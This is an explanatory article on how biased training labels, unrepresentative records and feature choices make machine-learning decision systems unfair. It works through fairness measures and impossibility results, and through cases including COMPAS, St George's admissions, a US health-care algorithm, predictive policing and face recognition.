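# Bias from training data and input features in AI decision systems, and why it is rarely tested for

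## How a decision system learns from records, and how fairness is measured

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use software to help them decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a visit from a fraud investigator. Much of that software uses machine learning, in which a program derives the rules from records of past cases instead of a person writing them. Such a system can treat people unfairly by race, sex, age or another protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The unfairness may come from the records or from the designers' choice of which facts about a person the system may use. The legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) writes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many of the risks are similar whether the software decides alone or only advises an official, because people tend to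 follow a computer's advice.

### From records to a decision

A hypothetical lender has records of 50,000 past loans. Each record lists what the lender knew about the applicant at the time: income, debts, years in the current job and postcode. These are the features. The record also shows whether the loan was "repaid" or "defaulted", which is the label. The lender wants to know whether someone is a good risk, but it cannot observe that, so it uses something it can observe as the target: repayment in full within three years. It sets aside 2,000 of the records for later use, and the other 48,000 are the training data.

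In training, the program starts with arbitrary weights on the features, then repeatedly predicts the outcome of each past loan, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many rounds, the result is a model, a formula that turns an applicant's features into a score between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of repayment. The lender then picks a threshold, say 0.7, and approves everyone above it. A lower threshold means more loans and more defaults. Finally, the lender runs the model on the 2,000 loans it kept back. This held-out test is needed because a model can fit the quirks of its training data and do much worse on new applicants.

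Training rewards a model only for matching the labels. If the labels contain a consistent error, a model that reproduces it scores well both in training and on the held-out test.

Unfairness can enter this process at several points. The lender has outcomes only for people it lent money to, so the applicants its loan officers turned away have no label. What counts as a default can also differ between groups, for instance if staff gave one group extra weeks to pay and declared the other in default at once (label bias). The designers' choice of features can also introduce unfairness. If they drop rent payments, careful tenants look riskier than they are, and if they keep postcode, it may work as a proxy, a feature from which a model can in effect infer race.

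### The group measures

Suppose the 2,000 held-out loans are split evenly between two groups, A and B. All these people got a loan, so the lender knows how each loan turned out and can compare that with what the model would have decided.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves, borrower repaid (true positive) | 480 | 240 |
| Model approves, borrower defaulted (false positive) | 120 | 60 |
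| Model refuses, borrower repaid (false negative) | 120 | 160 |
| Model refuses, borrower defaulted (true negative) | 280 | 540 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In group A, 600 people repaid, and in group B, 400 did. The base rate, which is the share of people who truly have the outcome, is therefore 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The usual measures of fairness are all calculated by dividing one cell or sum of cells by another.

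| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ everyone | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 30% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | approved defaulters ÷ all approved | 20% | 20% |

Statistical parity means equal selection rates, and the model's rates differ by 30 percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, here 30% ÷ 60%, or 0.5. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so this lender would fail by a wide margin.

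*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined a newer measure, equal opportunity, as equal true positive rates. Under this measure, people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The model fails this test too, because it rejects 40% of the reliable borrowers in group B and 20% of those in group A. A stricter measure, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. The model's false discovery rate, however, is the same for both groups. One in five approved loans goes bad in each group, so a lender who looked only at its approved loans would see nothing wrong.

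Hardt and colleagues proposed their measure because they thought statistical parity "seriously flawed". A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B, which may well happen without ill will when group B has few training records. Statistical parity also rules out the ideal model, because a lender with perfect foresight would approve the 600 repayers in group A and the 400 in group B, and the resulting impact ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule. Both objections are sound, but they assume the label is accurate. Statistical parity is the only measure here that doesn't use the label, which is a serious advantage for anyone who doubts the records.

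### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose the lender tries to repair its model by lowering the threshold for group B alone, until the model approves 320 of the 400 repayers and 180 of the 600 defaulters. The true positive rate is now 80% in both groups, and the false positive rate is 30% in both. The selection rate in group B rises to 50% and the impact ratio to 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 180 of the 500 approved borrowers in group B default, a false discovery rate of 36% against 20% in group A. Because approved borrowers in group B are now more likely to default, the lender has a reason to charge that group more interest. Full statistical parity would cost the lender even more, because approving 600 people in a group with 400 repayers means at least 200 defaults.

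No cleverer model would escape this entirely, because the measures are tied together by arithmetic. Write p for a group's base rate. The number of false positives is the false positive rate times the number of defaulters, and the number of true positives is the true positive rate times the number of repayers. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × true positive rate

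where FDR is the false discovery rate. For group A that is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, and for group B 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.10, as in the table. If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The only way out is a lender that never approves a defaulter, or never approves a repayer.

Chouldechova (2017) derived this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) had already proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, which applies to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay. The second is that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and the third is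 that defaulters do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and all three can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a human official's judgement.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them with later arrest records, and counted every score above 4 as "higher risk". Here a positive result is bad for the defendant. A false positive is someone the tool rated higher risk but the police did not arrest again within two years.

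ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the tool rated as higher risk 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, or 45%, and 349 of the 1,488 white ones, or 23%. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants low risk. Northpointe answered that its scores were equally predictive for both races. This is roughly true on ProPublica's own counts, in which 63% of the higher-risk Black defendants and 59% of the higher-risk white defendants reoffended. ProPublica's rejoinder accepted this but argued that such a comparison reflects the position of the judge, who wants to know what a score means. A defendant who will not reoffend is instead concerned with the chance of being wrongly marked as dangerous.

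The two quantities are easy to mix up. At one point, the same rejoinder mistakenly gave 45% as the share of Black defendants labelled higher-risk whom the tool had misclassified. That share, the false discovery rate, is 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants.

Chouldechova showed that both sides had counted correctly. In these data 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level while keeping predictive value equal, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She still considered the unequal error rates a problem. If a higher-risk rating added twelve months to a sentence, her formula implies that Black defendants who would never reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average,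 than white defendants who would never reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. At least in some cases, she preferred to give up equal predictive value, using different cutoffs for different groups if necessary.

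*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied its two-year cutoff, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values, on which Northpointe relied, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica relied. A more serious problem is that the labels record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and every measure computed from those labels is distorted too. The theorems take base rates as given and do not address whether the recorded rates are correct.

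### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers distinguished direct from indirect discrimination long before machine learning. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the United States, is deciding by a protected attribute or by something that stands in for it. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. According to the National Law Review, disparate treatment in employment law requires intent, but disparate impact can be unlawful without it. The impact ratio is evidence in disparate impact cases but does not decide them, because an employer can still defend the test as job-related and necessary to the business.

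The two ideas can conflict. Lowering the threshold for group B alone reduces the disparate impact of the lender's model, but it does so by treating applicants differently according to their group. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents American lenders, is suing over New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

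The US federal government has been retreating from disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule removing it from the regulation on equal access to credit. That regulation had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to the consumer-law group NCLC. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued in October to overturn the change. On hiring, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The employment regulator planned to rescind parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according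 to the National Law Review. The law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers could still be liable for disparate impact after that, because liability does not depend on the guidelines.

### Testing the data and testing the model

Every measure computed so far tests a finished model and needs only three facts about each person: the decision, the outcome and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because the tester doesn't need the features, the formula or the training data, which vendors often keep secret. This is why ProPublica could examine COMPAS from outside. However, these tests cannot be used to determine why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with quite different causes, some of which most people would call fair and some not, can produce identical statistics.

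A dataset fairness test checks the training data before a model is trained. The lender could compare group B's share of the records with its share of applicants, compare repayment rates between the groups, or check a sample of "default" labels against the original files. Passing a dataset test does not guarantee passing a model test, or the reverse. Even with accurate and complete records, the base rates would still be 60% and 40%, and the conflict that follows from them would remain. A model can also score well on equal opportunity because the labels that define who "truly" repays are skewed.

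People disagree about how records and inputs make a decision system unfair. Some blame labels that carry old prejudice, some blame missing people or outdated records, and others blame the choice of features. Among those who blame the features, some would remove every input that stands in for race or sex, while others argue that this discards information that protects the group it is meant to help. People also disagree about how to repair biased records. Engineers can reweight or relabel them, but to do it properly they need some idea of how wrong the records are, and usually nobody has a correct set to compare them with. The fairness calculations in this section take minutes once the counts are available, yet few organisations appear to do them. People dispute whether these organisations lack the data on race and sex, the skill or a reason to look.

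## The view that past prejudice enters through the labels

Many researchers who study unfair decision systems look first at the labels, the outcomes recorded in the training data. A model learns to match its labels, so more data or a better algorithm only makes it copy their errors more exactly. On this view, the labels may be wrong because past decision-makers were prejudiced, because the designers chose a target that poorly measures what they care about, or because earlier decisions determined which outcomes were observed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) offers some experimental support for putting labels first, since flipping labels in the training data harmed fairness more than leaving out members of the disadvantaged group did.

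### A model that matches its records and is still unfair

Suppose a college has records on 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 500 in each group were qualified. The college admitted every qualified applicant from group A but turned down one in five qualified applicants from group B, and it admitted nobody who was unqualified. The recorded admission rates are therefore 50% for group A and 40% for group B.

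Suppose also that the 100 people the selectors wrongly rejected all came from one district, where nobody in group A lives. A model with district as a feature can learn the selectors' rule exactly and match all 2,000 records. How fair it looks then depends on whether the college compares the model's decisions with the records or with the truth.

| Measure | Group A | Group B, against the records | Group B, against true qualification |
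|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False discovery rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model's decisions match the records exactly, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds when measured against them. Its impact ratio is 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Yet it rejects 100 qualified people because of where they live.

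Testing on held-out records does not reveal this bias, because the same selectors produced those records. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) defines label bias as affecting test labels too. A fair model, which admitted all 500 qualified applicants from group B, would do worse on the held-out test than the unfair model, so a college choosing on this evidence would pick the unfair one. The fair model would appear to be wrong about 10% of group B, with a false discovery rate of 20% in that group and zero in group A.

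The selectors' prejudice appears in the records only as the gap between 50% and 40%, and accurate records would contain the same gap if only 40% of group B were qualified. Distinguishing prejudice from a real difference in qualification requires evidence from outside the records.

A model can also make the original unfairness worse. Suppose there are 500 qualified applicants in each group, and the selectors used to turn down one in five of those in group B at random. If the model can tell the groups apart, it will score qualified members of group A at 1.0 and qualified members of group B at 0.8. If the college admits everyone who scores above 0.7, all the qualified applicants get in and the old prejudice has no effect. But if it fills 600 places from the highest score down, it admits 500 people from group A and 100 from group B. It then rejects four fifths of the qualified applicants in group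 B, compared with the one fifth that the selectors rejected.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analysed a general version of this problem. In their model, even the best possible rule is wrong about a share η of each group, and a biased labeller then marks each truly positive member of group B as negative with probability ν. Among the members of group B whom the best rule would accept, the share with a positive label is

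(1 − η)(1 − ν)

When this falls below one half, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the records rejects everybody in group B. If η is one third, this happens when the labeller has mislabelled more than a quarter of the positives. With less mislabelling than that and unlimited data, the bias does no harm.

### Prejudiced selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applicants. He studied how he and his fellow assessors made their choices and wrote rules to imitate them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the program and the assessors both graded the 1979 applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace people, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening.

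In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The commission found that a non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points and that women lost three points on average. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, wrote that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. The commission published its report in February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988).

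Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias that the school already had. Franglen seems to have thought so too. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls telling him that the program was illegal, to which he replied, "It used to be worse". The agreement figure is weaker evidence of existing bias than it looks. Sixty applicants in 2,000 is 3%, and the program disagreed with the assessors about 5 to 10% of the time, so all 60 could fall within the disagreements. Franglen's statement to an internal review that he had derived the rules on names and birthplaces from earlier admissions is stronger evidence.

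St George's is often cited as a case of biased training data, including by Zuiderveen Borgesius, although Franglen wrote and adjusted the rules by hand. The difference matters little here, because he kept changing the program until it matched the panel's gradings, which is what a training procedure does automatically. The school then used agreement with the panel as its test. Because the rules were written down, they were at least available as evidence. St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. Of its students, 12% had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

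Amazon's abandoned CV screener is a more famous but less clear example. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

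Dastin does not state what outcome Amazon's models were trained to predict. If they were trained to predict whom Amazon had hired, and recruiters had favoured men, the case would be like St George's. But a model that rewarded resemblance to past applicants would favour men because most applicants were men, even if no recruiter had been prejudiced. The models also often recommended unqualified people, so prejudice can hardly have been the only fault in the data. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

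### A target that stands in badly for what matters

A model can learn the wrong thing from accurate records. Zuiderveen Borgesius takes an example from the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, in which an employer uses software to find good employees and defines them as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, trains and traffic will make them late more often. A model trained on accurate attendance records will then rank them lower than their work deserves.

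The best evidence for this comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, many health systems use software to choose the patients, and by industry estimates these tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used tools. They had access to its inputs, its scores, the target it was trained on and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers almost never get. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

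The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

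The scores were close to unbiased as predictions of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. If one group receives less care for the same illness, an accurate forecast of spending will understate that group's need. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and warn that an audit that begins after someone has chosen the target can miss the fault.

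The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on how ill people turned out to be, which could not be available to any model in advance. People often mistakenly cite the figure, as Ragnedda and Ruiu do, as the effect of replacing cost with a better target.

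To test the effect of changing the target, the researchers used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the label. These are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
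| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is smaller than the famous one, but the share still nearly doubled because of a change that many developers would have regarded as a technical detail. An insurer that cares only about spending would be somewhat worse off, since the patients selected for illness account for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%.

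The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### When decisions determine what gets recorded

The system itself can also cause outcomes to be missing. The lender in the earlier example never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid. Police records have the same gap, and its effects can build up from day to day.

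Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared two maps of drug crime in Oakland, California. One showed the police department's drug arrests in 2010. The other estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's make-up. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, varying mostly with population density. Arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere. The survey has errors too, since people may hide their drug use, but Lum and Isaac argue that people have much more reason to hide it from the police.

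They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of crime-prediction software, on the police data for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, with no information about individuals.

The feedback loop begins with an area where police have recorded a lot of crime, perhaps because they patrolled it heavily. The software predicts more crime there, so the department sends more officers. They find offences they would otherwise have missed and record them, which raises the next prediction. Offences in other areas go unseen, so the data contain no evidence against the forecast. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent officers. Over the year,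 the algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability to most crime being in the places it was already targeting.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that the loop can run away even when police correctly record everything they see. Their simplest model has one officer and two areas. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area, puts the ball back and, if a crime turns up, adds another of the same colour. If visits find a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, the share of visits to area B eventually approaches 100%. If the two rates are equal, the urn settles at a random mixture that depends on the balls it started with, and the department never discovers that the areas are alike. An officer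 who chose areas at random would learn the true rates.

Residents also report crimes, wherever the officers are, and this makes the loop much weaker. Suppose crime is twice as common in area B as in area A, and the records give equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries. Area A has a third of the crime, and by Ensign and colleagues' formula it ends up with about 27% of the patrols, which is unfair but far from zero.

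Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported that PredPol defended itself by saying it did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair point about the company's product, but it also concedes the argument about drug records. Others objected that PredPol learned from crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified the description.

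However, police in Oakland did not act on these predictions. The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts had picked the hot spots. This offers some reassurance that the software was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts may have relied on the same records. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the Los Angeles trial did not test what happens after long use, when a feedback loop would have had time to develop.

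Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that feedback also occurs in ordinary hot-spot policing, where analysts use simple statistics to find high-crime areas. Predictive policing was more accurate and, on average, less biased over the period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs, including some with PredPol's method, the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods. The feedback therefore does not always hurt the same group. It amplifies an imbalance in the records, and the direction of that imbalance has to be checked city by city.

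### Better labels, and whether they exist

If the labels are the problem, one remedy is to choose better ones. Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the tool's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, without changing the features or the training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They concluded that "label biases are fixable". Developers may not need much data to compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three health-care targets from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

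When the target is right but individual labels are suspect, people can go back to the files and relabel them. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) offers a way to choose which files to check first. For a given person, the method searches for a few training labels that would change the model's decision if flipped. It cannot determine whether those labels are wrong, but a reviewer could start with them instead of reading 48,000 loan files.

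The remedy for outcomes hidden by past decisions is to collect some of them at random. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. This costs money because some of them will default. A police department could send some patrols to areas chosen at random. Ensign and colleagues also show that a department can adjust the data it feeds to the software so that the software does not keep sending patrols back to the same areas regardless of their true crime rates.

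Blum and Stangl propose an easier remedy, which leaves the bad labels in place. They proved that a model trained on biased records can recover the best rule if it must also satisfy equal opportunity on those records. The proof assumes that the labeller makes mistakes at random, so the people in group B who kept their positive label are a representative sample of all who deserved one. In the college with 600 places, the requirement would lead to 300 admissions from each group. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) also found that fairness constraints could raise accuracy in experiments on standard income and credit datasets with deliberately flipped labels.

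One assumption of the proof is that the two groups have equal base rates, which is often what is in dispute. The constraint would also not help the 100 applicants from the unlucky district, because in that case the model already admits everyone with a positive label in both groups and so satisfies equal opportunity on the records. Real prejudice is probably more like the second case than the first, since selectors tend to follow patterns.

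All these remedies face the objection that an unbiased outcome may not exist. Obermeyer and colleagues write that there is no single, precise way to measure health. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. Employers who replace past hiring decisions with supervisors' ratings may only be exchanging one group's prejudice for another's. Residents' reports of crime are skewed too. Semsar and colleagues describe Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of Bogotá, in which software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less crime, whatever the true crime rate.

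The reply is that a new target only has to be better than the one in use, and it is often possible to tell whether it is. Under-diagnosis would make Black patients look healthier than they are, so the true gap in illness at equal scores is probably larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured, and switching the target from cost to illness is still an improvement. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which do not depend on spending, also show that Black patients are sicker at equal scores. This reply is convincing for health care, where there are several independent measures to compare, but much weaker for drug crime. Even officers sent out at random choose whom to stop and search, and the best alternative to their records is a survey of what people will admit to. A police department may therefore do better not to forecast drug crime at all, and PredPol said that it did not.

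## The view that the data leave people out or are out of date

Accurate records can still lead to unfair decisions if they include too few people from one group, or if the world has changed since they were collected. On this view, a model can fail a group even when its labels contain no prejudice, and the solution is to collect better data. This solution is attractive because more data can reduce the errors for one group without adding any for another. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) point out in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that most methods of making a model fairer restrict it or alter its data, which can make it less accurate. Some methods equalise error rates by randomising some of the predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unethical when the task is to judge how ill a patient is.

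### Why a small group gets worse predictions

Suppose that 45,600 of the lender's 48,000 training records come from group A and 2,400 from group B. In group A, people who have been in their job longer are more likely to repay. Many people in group B do seasonal work, so a short time in the current job is a weak predictor of whether they will repay. If the model is a simple formula with one weight for time in the job, training will set that weight to suit group A, where most of the errors are. An adjustment that corrects 1% of the decisions about group A removes 456 errors. If it also makes 15% of the decisions about group B wrong, it adds 360. The total error falls, so training keeps the adjustment.

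A more flexible model can learn a separate rule for group B, but it has few cases to learn from. Suppose 1,900 borrowers in group A and 100 in group B have the same combination of income, debts and time in the job, and that 72% of such people in either group would repay. The standard error of the model's estimate of that rate is about 1 percentage point for group A and 4.5 points for group B. If the model refuses people whose estimated repayment rate is below 70%, the chance that it mistakenly refuses all these borrowers is about 3% in group A and 33% in group B. The error can also favour a group, since a true rate of 68% would often be estimated at 72%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many records.

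### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues split a group's error into three parts to find out how much of it more data could remove. Imagine training the same program on many different samples of records and taking a majority vote of the resulting models. Imagine also the best prediction that anyone could make from the available features. Noise is how often that best prediction is wrong. Bias, which in this statistical sense has nothing to do with prejudice, is how often the majority vote differs from the best prediction. Variance is how often a single model differs from the majority vote. For each group,

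expected error = noise + bias + variance

For yes-or-no predictions, the terms need reweighting because a model that disagrees with a wrong majority vote happens to be right. The gap between two groups is then the sum of the gaps in the three parts. Here is an example with invented figures for the lender.

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10% | 12% | Better features |
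| Bias | 1% | 4% | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 1% | 6% | More records |
| Total | 12% | 22% | |

More records from group B could close at most half of this ten-point gap, if they brought that group's variance down to group A's level. They would not reduce the noise. If most defaults in group B follow an illness, and nothing in the loan file predicts illness, more files would not help predict those defaults. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it gets extra information or does worse than the best possible model. Extra records would also do little about the bias of a model that is too simple. They would move its single weight for time in the job towards the value that suits group B, making predictions for group A somewhat less accurate.

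Developers can estimate variance by retraining on random subsets of their records. Noise and bias are much harder to measure, because nobody has the best possible model to compare with, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also notes. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest training on more and more records and plotting each group's error. The error usually follows a curve of the form

error = αn^(−β) + δ

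where n is the number of records. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is what would remain with unlimited data. Estimating δ from a limited sample is difficult, so such forecasts are rough.

Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks and found mixed support for the view that more data is the answer. The most favourable case was predicting book review ratings, where the model's mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. They forecast that collecting more reviews for the less represented sex might remove the gap completely.

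The second task was to predict from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. It wrongly classed 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records cut the gap between women and men in missed high earners by 40%. With unlimited records, that gap was forecast to be about 4 points, and the gap in false positives about 8 points, which is no better than the existing one.

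Better features might help more. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men, perhaps because the available features explained men's salaries better. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories.

### Intensive care and skin disease

Their third task was to predict, from clinical notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care, which of 25,879 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston would die in hospital. The model's error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, and highest for patients recorded as "Other", who made up 14.8%. White patients made up 70.8% and should have had the lowest error rate if under-representation were the main problem. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, yet the model's error rates for them were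 very different.

More training records reduced the errors in every group and narrowed some of the gaps between groups. Large gaps remained among patients with particular illnesses, with error rates ranging across ethnic groups from 12% to 30% for cancer patients and from 5% to 20% for heart patients. A hospital could use such a breakdown to decide what data to collect next. A group's share of the records is a poor guide to how well a model will work for it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* also found, in experiments from 2025, that under-representation matters less than many people had thought.

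Skin disease offers better support for collecting more data. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues published 656 photographs of skin conditions across a range of skin tones, with diagnoses confirmed in the laboratory. Leading diagnostic programs did worse on the dark-skinned patients. When the researchers trained the programs further on these photographs, the gap in performance between light and dark skin closed. This is close to a direct test of whether adding the missing patients removes the bias.

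### Face recognition from Gender Shades to the British police

The best-known evidence for this view comes from software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a face as a man's or a woman's. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin tone. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a developer who relied on them could easily have missed this gap. Buolamwini and Gebru did not have the companies' training data, so they could not establish what caused the gap.

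Their work prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to start measuring such differences in late 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The institute tested 189 algorithms on a different task, matching two photographs of the same person. Rates of false matches often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Many algorithms confused Asian faces far more often than white ones, but those developed in Asia showed no such dramatic difference. Asian developers probably trained on more Asian faces, so this is a good hint that training data matter, although the institute did not investigate causes.

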